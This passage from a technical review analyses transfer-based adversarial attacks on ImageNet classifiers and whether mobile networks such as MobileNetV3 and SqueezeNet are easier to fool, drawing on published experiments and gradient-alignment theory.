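rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (g_t · sign(g_s))

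Where the two gradients have the same sign, the step raises the target's loss. Where the signs differ, it lowers it. The rise is largest when the signs match everywhere, and it then equals ε · ‖g_t‖₁, where ‖g_t‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the gradient's entries with their minus signs removed. An attacker with full access to the target gets exactly this much from FGSM. A transfer attacker gets a fraction of it:

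alignment = (g_t · sign(g_s)) / ‖g_t‖₁

Alignment lies between −1 and 1. If the two gradients have the same sign on colour values that hold 70% of the target's total gradient, alignment is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this relation for several kinds of perturbation limit in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). When the limit is on the overall size of the change (the L2 norm, which Zhou and colleagues also used), alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

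A higher loss doesn't always change the answer. Take a classifier with two categories and a single score, positive when it is right, and let the loss be minus that score. The attack succeeds once the loss has risen by more than the original score, which is the margin m. With 1,000 categories, the margin is the correct label's lead over its strongest rival, and g_t is the gradient of minus that lead. The condition for success is then

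ε × ‖g_t‖₁ × alignment > m

A network's vulnerability depends on its margin divided by the size of its gradient, m/‖g_t‖₁, which is roughly the smallest ε at which an attacker with full access succeeds. A large gradient alone does not make a network vulnerable, because doubling all of its scores would double both the gradient and the margin without changing any of its predictions.

Here is an example with an image of only four colour values, ε = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5. The target's gradient is (4, −3, 2, −1), so its L1 norm is 10.

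| Source of the step | Signs of the step | Rise in the target's loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | +, −, +, − | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0 | Fooled |
| Surrogate P | +, −, +, + | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 − 1) = 0.8 | Fooled |
| Surrogate Q | +, +, +, − | 0.1 × (4 − 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.4 | Not fooled |

Each surrogate gets one of the four signs wrong. P's error is on the value that affects the target least, while Q's is on one that affects it three times as much. An experimenter who had only Q would conclude that this target is robust. Q's attack would succeed with ε above 0.125, or against a target with the same gradient and a margin of 0.3.

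In a real image, even weak alignment can be enough. If the surrogate's signs were unrelated to the target's gradient, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the typical change in loss would be ε times the L2 norm of g_t. For a gradient with 150,528 entries of equal size, the L1 norm is 388 times the L2 norm. A surrogate with an alignment of 0.05 would therefore change the target's loss about 19 times as much as random signs typically do.

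Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, improved alignment without changing either network. The gradient at a single image contains a lot of local noise, so they averaged the surrogate's gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image. In the two pairs of networks they checked, the averaged gradient was closer in direction to the target's gradient. They then attacked ResNet-152 using DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, with a budget of 15/255. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for the same number of gradient computations. The target was the same in both cases, so its sensitivity and margins can't explain the difference.

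The estimate is only approximate, because g_t changes as the image changes. The formula implies that no transferred perturbation can do more damage than full-access FGSM with the same budget, but *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a clear exception. A small ResNet for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, kept 27.5% accuracy under full-access FGSM but only 6.6% under PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy. PGD can do more damage because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes. The formula is better for explaining why two targets differ than for predicting how often an attack will work.

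### Simple surrogates and simple targets

Demontis and colleagues also studied how a model's complexity, meaning its capacity to fit its training data, affects an attack when the model is the target and when it is the surrogate. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten eights from nines, using 5,900 images for each target and 5,900 different ones for each surrogate. They used six learning methods, including neural networks, and trained a more complex and a less complex classifier with each.

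Less complex targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under full-access attack. Less complex surrogates produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the surrogate's loss. If training on a different sample of images would change that loss a lot, an attack may be exploiting a quirk of one training run that the target doesn't share. The more closely the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer a transferred attack came to being as damaging as a full-access one. An experiment on detecting malicious Android apps gave broadly similar results.

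The two versions of the neural network in the experiment were the same size, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The "less complex" one was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the experiment doesn't show that small networks are hard to attack. MobileNet has far fewer weights than a large ResNet, but that doesn't make its loss smoother in the way that weight decay does.

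The statistical test of the targets also used full-access attacks, so it supports a lower maximum for the damage, which isn't quite the same as less damage from transferred attacks. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning methods. In their results, the more complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool. Two convolutional networks with different blocks are more similar than a logistic classifier and a neural network, but comparing their gradient sizes without considering their margins would still be risky.

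### Margins and the gap between two boundaries

The margin corresponds geometrically to the distance from an image to the decision boundary, the surface where a model's answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured such distances for several kinds of model trained on handwritten digits by moving each image in the direction of an adversarial example and noting where each model's answer changed.

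In an experiment with two undefended neural networks, an image had to move an average distance of 1.64 to cross the first network's decision boundary. The second network's boundary was on average 0.32 nearer or farther. The attack moved the image by 5, far enough to pass both. An attacker without access to the target therefore does well to use the whole budget instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake.

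A thin margin also lets more surrogates succeed. Suppose fooling a model takes a fraction α of the greatest effect the budget allows. Tramèr and colleagues prove that, to first order and with a limit on the perturbation's overall size, at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions are each sufficient (rounded down, and never more than the number of inputs). The limit is four directions when α is 0.5 and 25 when α is 0.2. Attacks from surrogates whose gradients are perpendicular to one another can therefore all fool a target with thin margins. In one test with two networks, an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and an average of 25 of them also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

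But a shared weakness doesn't guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digits task on which adversarial examples didn't transfer between linear and quadratic models, even though both models were accurate and easy to fool directly.

Similarity between two networks can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. In a five-step attack, Wu and colleagues fooled VGG-13 with 58.7% of the examples from DenseNet-121, but fooled DenseNet-121 with only 15.9% of those from VGG-13. (Their text gives the second figure as 19.1%, but their table lists that as the FGSM result.) Swapping the surrogate and the target doesn't change the angle between their gradients at a given image, but it does change the target's sensitivity and margin, and the amount of noise in the gradient that the attacker follows.

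### Conflicting predictions for small targets

These arguments conflict for a small target such as SqueezeNet. If less capacity means smaller gradients, it should be hard to fool. But a network with 58% accuracy probably gets many of its correct answers by a narrow margin, which should make it easy to fool. It could still be hard to fool if it relies on different details of the picture than large surrogates do, and so aligns poorly with them.

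The link between capacity and gradient size is unreliable. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, varied the number of filters in a network with four convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. On digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the networks with more filters had smaller gradients. The wider networks also resisted full-access FGSM and PGD better, counting only images that each network had classified correctly.

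The wider networks showed no such gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer and doesn't follow the gradient of the ordinary training loss. One possible reason is that this loss flattens out when a network is nearly certain of its answer, so its gradient can shrink without the decision boundary moving any further away. When Sun and colleagues enlarged the training set, gradients shrank and confidence rose, but they don't report confidence for the wider networks. Whatever the reason, it isn't safe to assume that a network with fewer weights has smaller gradients.

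The same paper offers some support for the argument from margins. When Sun and colleagues trained networks to distinguish increasing numbers of categories, resistance to attack generally fell, as expected if adding categories reduces the margin between the correct label and its closest competitor.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity by running transfer attacks. They compared their CIFAR-10 ResNet with a version whose layers were up to ten times as wide, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The figures below are accuracies under attack for networks with standard training, so a higher figure means a more robust network.

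| Attack and surrogate | Narrow target | Wide target |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, from a narrow network | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| FGSM, from a wide network | 27.6% | 21.3% |
| PGD, from a narrow network | 6.6% | 10.9% |
| PGD, from a wide network | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The wide target did slightly better against a narrow surrogate and worse against a wide one, probably because the gradients of two wide networks are better aligned. Mądry and colleagues conclude that capacity reduces transfer, with a few close exceptions. That conclusion relies heavily on their adversarially trained networks. With standard training, transfer increased with capacity in two of the four comparisons.

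Among these capacity experiments, only those by Wu and colleagues give figures for ImageNet networks. They studied surrogates and found that examples from deeper networks tend to transfer less well, but their results can also be used to compare targets. They attacked two networks from each of three families, using 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The table gives success rates for the five-step attack with a budget of 15/255, excluding attacks within a family.

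| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | – | 49.2% | 35.8% | 58.0% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-101 | – | – | 46.9% | 43.2% | 41.6% | 40.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8% | 50.7% | – | – | 58.7% | 57.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3% | 54.6% | – | – | 56.0% | 55.9% |
| VGG-13 | 26.8% | 10.8% | – | – | – | – |
| VGG-16 | 26.1% | 11.1% | – | – | – | – |

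The two VGG surrogates also fooled DenseNet-121 more often than DenseNet-161, by 15.9% to 11.7% and by 16.8% to 13.2%. The smaller member of the family was therefore easier to fool in all twelve comparisons, and also in all twelve with FGSM. The gap ranges from trivial, as for the VGG networks when DenseNet-161 was the surrogate, to more than twofold. Thinner margins would explain this, since smaller members of a family are usually less accurate, but size and accuracy change together here, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

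For fully connected targets trained on digits, depth had little effect on how often attacks transferred. Adversarial examples from a network with two hidden layers succeeded 52.9% of the time against a target with no hidden layers, 48.3% against one with four and 49.4% against one with eight. The surrogate's depth mattered much more, with examples succeeding about 63% of the time when the surrogate had no hidden layers and about 30% when it had eight.

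LeNet, a small early convolutional network with only 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, did resist transferred attacks. FGSM examples from ResNet-20 succeeded 71.6% of the time against a DenseNet with 94.2% accuracy, but only 25.4% of the time against LeNet. Even the 25.4% probably overstates the attack's effect, because LeNet's ordinary error rate was 23.1% and Wu and colleagues don't say that they removed the images it already got wrong. They think LeNet makes a poor surrogate because a network that has learned the data badly has a very different decision boundary from accurate ones. That would equally explain why attacks transfer poorly to it.

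When the surrogate and target belong to the same family, the evidence suggests that smaller targets are easier to fool. If the families differ, poor alignment between the two networks can outweigh the target's thin margins. SqueezeNet and the MobileNets belong to different families from the usual surrogates, but none of these experiments included them, and most used networks far smaller or older than MobileNetV3.

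### An objection to the evidence behind the theories

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, argue that researchers tested at least ten theories of transfer with incomplete black-box protocols. These include the gradient account of Demontis and colleagues, the shared directions of Tramèr and colleagues, and a 2020 paper on model complexity by Wu and Zhu. They criticise the tests for using large perturbation budgets, small architectures, and targets with weak defences or none. Their own protocol uses ImageNet, a budget of 4/255, and targets that include adversarially trained networks. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the target was adversarially trained.

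They say they aren't challenging all the earlier work, since many theories were tested as well as they could be at the time. Their summary is slightly unfair to Demontis and colleagues because it lists only FGSM on digits and ordinary neural networks. Demontis and colleagues used a multi-step attack on several kinds of classifier, and tested it on malware as well as digits.

The lack of defended targets matters less for the MobileNets in apps, because developers usually start from public weights from standard training. The budget is a more serious problem. Wu and colleagues used 15/255 in 2018, nearly four times the 4/255 that Djilani and colleagues recommend. A large enough budget overcomes thick margins as well as thin ones, so differences between targets may look smaller at 15/255 than at 4/255, or the targets may even rank differently.

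### Hypotheses about single components

The capacity experiments don't isolate any of the components that set the MobileNets and SqueezeNet apart, so the predictions below are hypotheses from applying the first-order condition to the designs. A fair test would change one component, retrain the network where necessary, and compare the two versions on images that both classify correctly. It should also measure gradients and margins, because a change in either could change the success rate.

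*Depthwise filtering* may lower alignment with surrogates that use standard convolutions. Without an activation function between a depthwise convolution and the 1×1 convolution after it, a standard convolution could compute the same result. The separable layer is therefore close to a restricted standard layer, and the restricted network may learn to rely on different patterns. Howard and colleagues' two versions of MobileNet, one with standard and one with separable convolutions, would be a good test of this because their accuracy differs by only about one point. Attacks from ResNet or VGG should succeed less often on the separable version. The difference should shrink or reverse if the surrogate also uses separable convolutions.

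The effect of *squeeze-and-excitation* should depend on the kind of perturbation. If the subnetwork multiplies a channel u by a factor a, a small change to the image alters the product by about a·Δu + u·Δa, and only networks with this component have the second term. Fine noise mostly cancels out in the channel averages that determine a, but a faint tint across the picture doesn't. The hypothesis is that squeeze-and-excitation makes a network easier to fool with broad, even changes and has little effect on fine-grained ones. An experimenter can test this without retraining by recording the factors for the clean image and keeping them fixed while the network processes the altered one. If the hypothesis is right, accuracy should rise for broad changes and hardly move for fine ones.

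Hard-swish may make a target less like the many surrogates that use ReLU. The slope of ReLU is either 0 or 1. Between −3 and 3, the slope of hard-swish is (2x + 3)/6, which rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and is negative until x reaches −1.5. If this difference affects transfer, ReLU surrogates should fool MobileNetV3 less often than they fool a version that uses ReLU throughout, and hard-swish surrogates should show no such gap. The steeper slopes near 3 could also enlarge the target's gradient and hide the effect, although smaller weights in later layers can offset this.

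Shortcuts may make the gradients of different networks more similar, because a change in a block's input also reaches the next block directly. If so, removing the ten shortcuts from MobileNetV2 should reduce transfer from ResNet more than transfer from VGG, which has no shortcuts. The comparison with VGG is needed because removing shortcuts will probably also reduce accuracy and shrink the margins, which would increase transfer from both surrogates. The ImageNet results of Wu and colleagues fit the hypothesis in one respect, since DenseNet surrogates fooled the ResNets far more often than VGG surrogates did. But VGG differs from the other two families in many ways besides lacking shortcuts.

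*Fire modules* may filter out part of a transferred perturbation. When a squeeze layer reduces 128 channels to 16, there are at least 112 independent ways to change the 128 values at any position without affecting the 16 sums, and SqueezeNet has no shortcut to carry those changes past the module. Widening the squeeze layers, as Iandola and colleagues did, should then make the network easier to fool at equal margins. The wider version is also more accurate, so a test would have to control for margin, for example by matching images on it. The hypothesis would fail if the 16 sums capture the patterns that every accurate network relies on, since a perturbation from a good surrogate changes those patterns most.

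## Comparisons across many ImageNet networks

The largest transfer experiments test the same attacks on many publicly available networks. They can show whether the MobileNets and SqueezeNet are unusually easy or hard to fool, and how much that depends on the surrogate, but they can't isolate the effect of a component such as squeeze-and-excitation.

### Eighteen networks in 2018

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, ranging from AlexNet to NASNet, a large network designed by a search program in 2017. They computed adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the other 17, giving 306 surrogate-target pairs. Three of the networks were versions of the original MobileNet.

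| Version | Width multiplier | Input size in pixels | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-0.25-128 | 0.25 | 128 by 128 | 0.5 million | 41.5% |
| MobileNet-0.50-160 | 0.50 | 160 by 160 | 1.4 million | 59.1% |
| MobileNet-1.0-224 | 1.0 | 224 by 224 | 4.3 million | 70.9% |

(The paper gives 128, 160 and 224 as the numbers of layers, but they are input sizes. All three versions have the same depth.)

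Before testing transfer, Su and colleagues attacked each network with full access. They looked for the smallest ε at which iterative FGSM could make the network choose a particular wrong label, picked at random. More accurate networks generally gave way to smaller changes. To describe this trade-off, they fitted a curve to six of the networks that offered the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. With colour values running from 0 to 1, it is

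smallest ε ≈ 0.029 × ln(error rate) + 0.062

where the error rate is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. At AlexNet's error rate of 43.1%, the curve gives 0.038, or about ten steps of 1/255. At NASNet's 17.3%, it gives 0.011, or about three steps.

None of the six networks was a MobileNet. MobileNet-0.50-160 has low accuracy, two points above AlexNet's, but that didn't make it robust. Su and colleagues found it more vulnerable than AlexNet on every measure they used.

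They conclude that architecture matters more than size, mainly because networks of the same family had similar robustness even when their sizes differed a lot. They also contrast AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and was the most robust network of all, with MobileNet-0.50-160. This example is weaker than they suggest, because AlexNet is also the larger of the two, so size could explain the difference just as well. NASNet is a better example, since it has 88.9 million parameters but was the easiest network to fool when the attacker had to produce the label the network rated least likely.

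Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust under the maximum-norm limit. This is consistent with the transfer results of Wu and colleagues, in which the smaller network in a family was always easier to fool.

In the transfer experiments, adversarial examples generated on VGG-16 and VGG-19 worked very well on all the other networks, including the three MobileNets. Examples from most other surrogates worked mainly within their own family, where success rates for ResNets and DenseNets came close to 100%. Su and colleagues suggest that the later designs all derive from VGG's plain stack of convolutions. If so, attacking a feature that VGG relies on would also disrupt networks with more elaborate blocks.

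Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite in the same year: their VGG surrogates were the weakest of three families. The difference in perturbation budgets may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues allowed changes of 15/255, while Su and colleagues ran iterative FGSM with limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or about 26/255, 51/255 and 77/255, the largest of which is plainly visible. The two groups also used different sets of trained weights.

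Su and colleagues' transfer rates probably exaggerate how vulnerable the two smaller MobileNets are. When a surrogate takes larger images than the target, Su and colleagues crop the adversarial image to its centre, because they found that resizing weakens the attack. A 128-by-128 crop keeps only 33% of the area of a 224-by-224 picture, and a 160-by-160 crop keeps 51%. Either may cut off much of the object. The transfer rate also includes the target's ordinary mistakes, because they exclude only the images that the surrogate misclassifies. The full-size MobileNet takes the same input size as VGG, so adversarial images made on VGG need no cropping.

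### MobileNetV3 and a ResNet of equal accuracy

A more recent study, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), avoids some of these problems and includes MobileNetV3. It uses four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, chosen from a set of 36, each with both standard and adversarial training. The results below are only for surrogates and targets with standard training, which used pretrained weights from TensorFlow.

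The surrogates were DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny. DenseNets pass each layer's output directly to all later layers in the same block, EfficientNet-B0 is a small network from Google, and ViT-Tiny is a vision transformer. Awad and colleagues computed adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 for 2,000 ImageNet pictures, two from each category, and measured how many each target still labelled correctly.

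Awad and colleagues applied this budget in the same units to every network. TensorFlow's MobileNet expects colour values between −1 and 1 and leaves the conversion from the usual 0 to 255 to a separate function. A perturbation of size 1 added after that conversion equals about 128 steps on the original scale. They therefore built the conversion into every network that lacked it, so that an ε of 16 always meant 16 steps on the original scale.

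### The MIG attack

The attack they used, momentum integrated gradients (MIG), is a variant of the iterative attacks described earlier. Instead of taking the gradient only at the current image, it takes it at 20 versions of the image, from nearly black to full brightness, and averages the results. For colour value i of an image x, it computes

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × (1/20) × Σ ∂f(k·x/20)/∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1 to 20

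where f is the surrogate's output for the correct label. A colour value of 0.6, for example, passes through 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and so on, up to 0.6. At each step, the attack scales the new result to a standard size and adds it to the total from earlier steps, which is the "momentum". The sign of the total then determines whether each colour value goes up or down. The method takes about seven times as long as 20 steps of PGD.

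MIG may transfer better than PGD because it averages gradients, which should remove some of the local noise from the surrogate's gradient, much as Wu and colleagues did by averaging over noisy copies of an image. Awad and colleagues instead credit MIG's ability to transfer between very different networks to implementation invariance, which means that two networks that compute the same function have the same integrated gradients. But ordinary gradients have this property too, so it can't explain why MIG transfers better than PGD.

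### Results for the matched pair

Two of the targets, MobileNetV3-Large and ResNet152, differed in clean accuracy by only five images out of 2,000, although ResNet152 has eleven times as many parameters. This makes them unusually easy to compare, because accuracy under attack and relative accuracy loss must give nearly the same ranking.

| Surrogate | MobileNetV3-Large, accuracy | MobileNetV3-Large, relative loss | ResNet152, accuracy | ResNet152, relative loss |
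|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.05% | – | 72.80% | – |
| DenseNet121 | 18.60% | 74.5% | 17.30% | 76.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.35% | 92.7% | 16.35% | 77.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 21.30% | 70.8% | 28.85% | 60.4% |
| ViT-Tiny | 26.25% | 64.1% | 34.60% | 52.5% |

Three of the four surrogates did more damage to MobileNetV3-Large than to ResNet152. The differences in accuracy under attack were 220 images with EfficientNet-B0 as the surrogate, 151 with MobileNetV2 and 167 with ViT-Tiny, which are too large to be due to chance. With DenseNet121, ResNet152 did worse by 26 images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

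Under the first-order estimate, MobileNetV3's larger losses have two possible explanations. Its gradients may align better with those of the surrogates, or they may be larger relative to its margins, making it more sensitive. Better alignment is plausible when the surrogate is EfficientNet-B0 or MobileNetV2, since both use inverted residual blocks, as MobileNetV3 does. It is less plausible for ViT-Tiny, which has no inverted residuals, depthwise convolutions or squeeze-and-excitation, yet MobileNetV3-Large still lost 11.6 points more than ResNet152 under attacks from ViT-Tiny.

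Greater sensitivity would explain that. DenseNet121 might be an exception because it resembles ResNet152 in using ordinary convolutions and carrying the outputs of earlier layers forward directly. Awad and colleagues didn't measure gradients or margins for these pairs, so this is only a guess.

The table includes the other six targets for comparison. It lists relative accuracy losses, calculated from the published accuracies, and is ordered by average loss. NASNet-Large and EfficientNetV2-L are large networks designed with the help of search programs, and ResNet-RS152 is an updated ResNet.

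| Target | Clean accuracy | DenseNet121 | EfficientNet-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-Tiny | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 73.05% | 74.5% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 64.1% | 75.5% |
| DenseNet201 | 74.80% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 63.9% | 54.2% | 71.7% |
| ResNet152 | 72.80% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 60.4% | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 76.20% | 65.9% | 81.2% | 50.5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| NASNet-Large | 80.60% | 66.3% | 70.0% | 49.3% | 40.6% | 56.6% |
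| ResNet-RS152 | 80.60% | 62.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| ViT-Base | 83.80% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 28.0% | 59.5% | 43.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 84.35% | 44.5% | 53.2% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 38.9% |

MobileNetV3-Large has the highest average loss, and its loss was the largest of the eight targets with every surrogate except DenseNet121. But targets with lower clean accuracy generally lost more, and the correlation between clean accuracy and average loss is −0.95. A straight line fitted to the eight averages predicts a loss of about 72% for MobileNetV3-Large and 73% for ResNet152. The actual loss is three points higher than predicted for MobileNetV3-Large and six points lower for ResNet152, so MobileNetV3-Large loses roughly what its accuracy would suggest. Eight targets are too few to be confident in this line, but they give little reason to think that the mobile design is exceptionally fragile.

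Su and colleagues found that more accurate networks were easier to fool, but in this comparison they are harder to fool. The results are compatible because Su and colleagues looked at the smallest change that fools a network when the attacker has full access to it, whereas this comparison uses transfer attacks. The more accurate targets may be harder to fool this way because they differ more from the small surrogates, or because newer training methods gave them wider margins.

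### Why EfficientNet-B0 beats MobileNetV2 against MobileNetV3

Surprisingly, MobileNetV2 was a weaker surrogate than EfficientNet-B0 for attacking its own successor, MobileNetV3-Large, which kept 21.30% accuracy against MobileNetV2's attacks and 5.35% against EfficientNet-B0's. Awad and colleagues think MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are vulnerable to the same changes because MobileNetV3 borrowed elements of EfficientNet's design.

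The blocks do match closely. EfficientNet-B0 consists mainly of inverted residual blocks with squeeze-and-excitation, and it uses the swish activation function, which hard-swish was designed to imitate. MobileNetV2 has the inverted residuals but not squeeze-and-excitation or swish. The history differs slightly from what Awad and colleagues suggest, since Google published both MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet in May 2019. Their resemblance comes largely from MnasNet. MobileNetV3-Large started from a MnasNet network, and the search that produced EfficientNet-B0 considered the same range of designs as the MnasNet search.

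A simpler explanation is that EfficientNet-B0 is a better surrogate in general. It caused a larger relative accuracy loss than MobileNetV2 on all eight targets. Its lead was 21.8 points against MobileNetV3-Large and averaged 22.0 points against the other seven, so this measure shows no added benefit from shared design.

Expressing the leads as ratios changes the result. Under attack from EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3-Large kept only 25% of the accuracy it had under attack from MobileNetV2. EfficientNet-B7 kept 38%, and the other six targets kept between 54% and 73%. The two targets with the lowest ratios are those whose blocks most resemble EfficientNet-B0's, which supports Awad and colleagues' explanation.

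The ratio is probably the better measure here. EfficientNet-B0's lead was largest against EfficientNet-B7, at 30.6 points. It couldn't have been that large against MobileNetV3-Large, because attacks made with MobileNetV2 had already removed 70.8% of that network's accuracy, leaving less than 30 points to lose. EfficientNet-B0 therefore seems to be a strong surrogate against all the targets, with an extra advantage against networks built like itself.

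There is weaker evidence that MobileNetV2 also has an advantage against its successor, MobileNetV3. DenseNet121 did more damage than MobileNetV2 to every target, but the gap was only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy for MobileNetV3-Large, compared with 7.3 to 18.6 points for the others. However, the gap between DenseNet121 and ViT-Tiny was also small for MobileNetV3-Large, at 7.7 points versus at least 12.5 for the other convolutional targets. ViT-Tiny has little in common with MobileNetV3, so the small gaps may just mean that DenseNet121 is a poor match for MobileNetV3-Large.

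Awad and colleagues used the same images, attack and budget for every pair, so these can't explain EfficientNet-B0's advantage. But they didn't vary the components that the networks share. They also use integrated gradients to argue that related networks rely on the same parts of an image, but the examples they show compare DenseNet121 with DenseNet201. For MobileNetV3, the evidence of similarity is the transfer result itself, so the argument is circular. They could test it by measuring how well EfficientNet-B0's gradients align with those of the two MobileNets, or by retraining EfficientNet-B0 without squeeze-and-excitation and repeating the attack.

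### Small networks among 41 targets

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, tested a larger set of targets, including SqueezeNet, using VGG16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10/255. They trained a generator, a neural network that outputs an altered version of a picture in a single pass, instead of computing a new gradient for each picture they attacked.

Earlier attacks of this kind trained one generator to disturb an entire layer of the surrogate. Nakka and Alahi found that one such attack, LTP, hardly changed about 83% of the layer's 512 channels and strongly changed only a few, which all responded to similar circular textures. Such an attack may have little effect on a target that doesn't rely on circular textures.

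NAT (Neuron Attack for Transferability) therefore trains a separate generator for each channel:

1. A generator alters a picture within the budget.
2. VGG16 processes the original and the altered picture as far as the chosen layer.
3. Training adjusts the generator to maximise the squared difference between the two outputs of one channel.

Nakka and Alahi trained all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, and ranked them by how often they fooled DenseNet121. They then trained the best 40 on the full set. DenseNet121 is also one of the 41 targets, so its result isn't a fair test of transfer to an unknown network.

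NAT's highest-ranked generator had an average fooling rate of 84.0% on 16 convolutional networks, 25.0% on seven vision transformers and 53.6% on 18 networks that the paper classes as hybrid or efficient. The best earlier attack on the convolutional group, LTP, reached 71.5%. If the attacker can try the outputs of ten generators on the target and needs only one to succeed, NAT's average for the convolutional group rises to 93.9%, but this is no longer a pure transfer attack.

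Nakka and Alahi identify the exact version of each target in the supplement to *NAT*. The main results label one target "MobileNet" and cite the 2017 paper, but it is MobileNetV3. Its clean accuracy is 74.84%, so it must be the large version. The SqueezeNet is version 1.1. The table below lists the networks designed for phones and similar devices, with ResNet152 and AlexNet for comparison. GAP, CDA, BIA and LTP are the earlier attacks. The last column is the average of the 40 generators' separate results, calculated from the supplement.

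| Target | Clean accuracy | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT, top generator | NAT, average of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.58% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 89.5% | 83.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 69.52% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 89.0% | 78.0% |
| MnasNet | 73.84% | 75.3% | 84.9% | 87.4% | 90.6% | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 74.84% | 51.6% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 60.2% | 84.3% | 71.1% |
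| GhostNetV2 | 75.92% | 69.5% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| ResNet152 | 78.05% | 49.6% | 52.2% | 55.7% | 68.5% | 89.1% | 75.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.88% | 50.7% | 48.2% | 50.9% | 42.2% | 49.8% | 47.7% |

The fooling rate here is the share of all 5,000 test pictures on which the attack changes the target's prediction, including pictures the target had already misclassified. This can make inaccurate networks look more vulnerable, because their wrong predictions often have low confidence. SqueezeNet misclassified 41.4% of the pictures before the attack. The top generator's fooling rate against it was 89.5%, so even if the generator changed every wrong prediction, it must also have changed at least 82% of the correct ones. The same calculation for MobileNetV3-Large, which had a fooling rate of 84.3%, gives at least 79%. Both networks are easy to fool with this attack, but the difference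 in their fooling rates doesn't prove that SqueezeNet's correct predictions were easier to change.

### Two close comparisons: AlexNet and MnasNet

SqueezeNet and AlexNet differ by less than two percentage points in accuracy on these images before any attack. But the 40 generators changed SqueezeNet's answers on 83.0% of the images on average, and AlexNet's on 47.7%. Every generator and all four earlier attacks fooled SqueezeNet more often than AlexNet. The small difference in initial accuracy can't account for the 35-point gap.

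Filter size may be one reason. VGG16 and SqueezeNet 1.1 begin with 3×3 filters, whereas AlexNet's first two layers use 11×11 and 5×5 filters. A fine pattern that strongly affects small filters may partly cancel out in large ones. But AlexNet is also far larger than SqueezeNet, so this comparison, like Su and colleagues' comparison of AlexNet with a MobileNet, can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

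Whatever the reason, the result counts against the hypothesis that Fire modules filter out transferred perturbations. The squeeze layers may remove some of the perturbation, but the rest still fools SqueezeNet on most images. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a wider SqueezeNet might do even worse, but the result doesn't show that narrow squeeze layers protect the network in practice.

The comparison of MnasNet and MobileNetV3-Large is more favourable to a mobile design. The two networks are related and their accuracies are one point apart, but all 40 generators had a lower fooling rate against MobileNetV3-Large, averaging 71.1% compared with 87.5% against MnasNet. PyTorch's version of MnasNet has inverted residual blocks but uses ReLU and has no squeeze-and-excitation. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that hard-swish makes a target less like a ReLU surrogate such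 as VGG16. However, the two networks also have different layer sizes and come from different training runs, so the difference can't yet be attributed to hard-swish.

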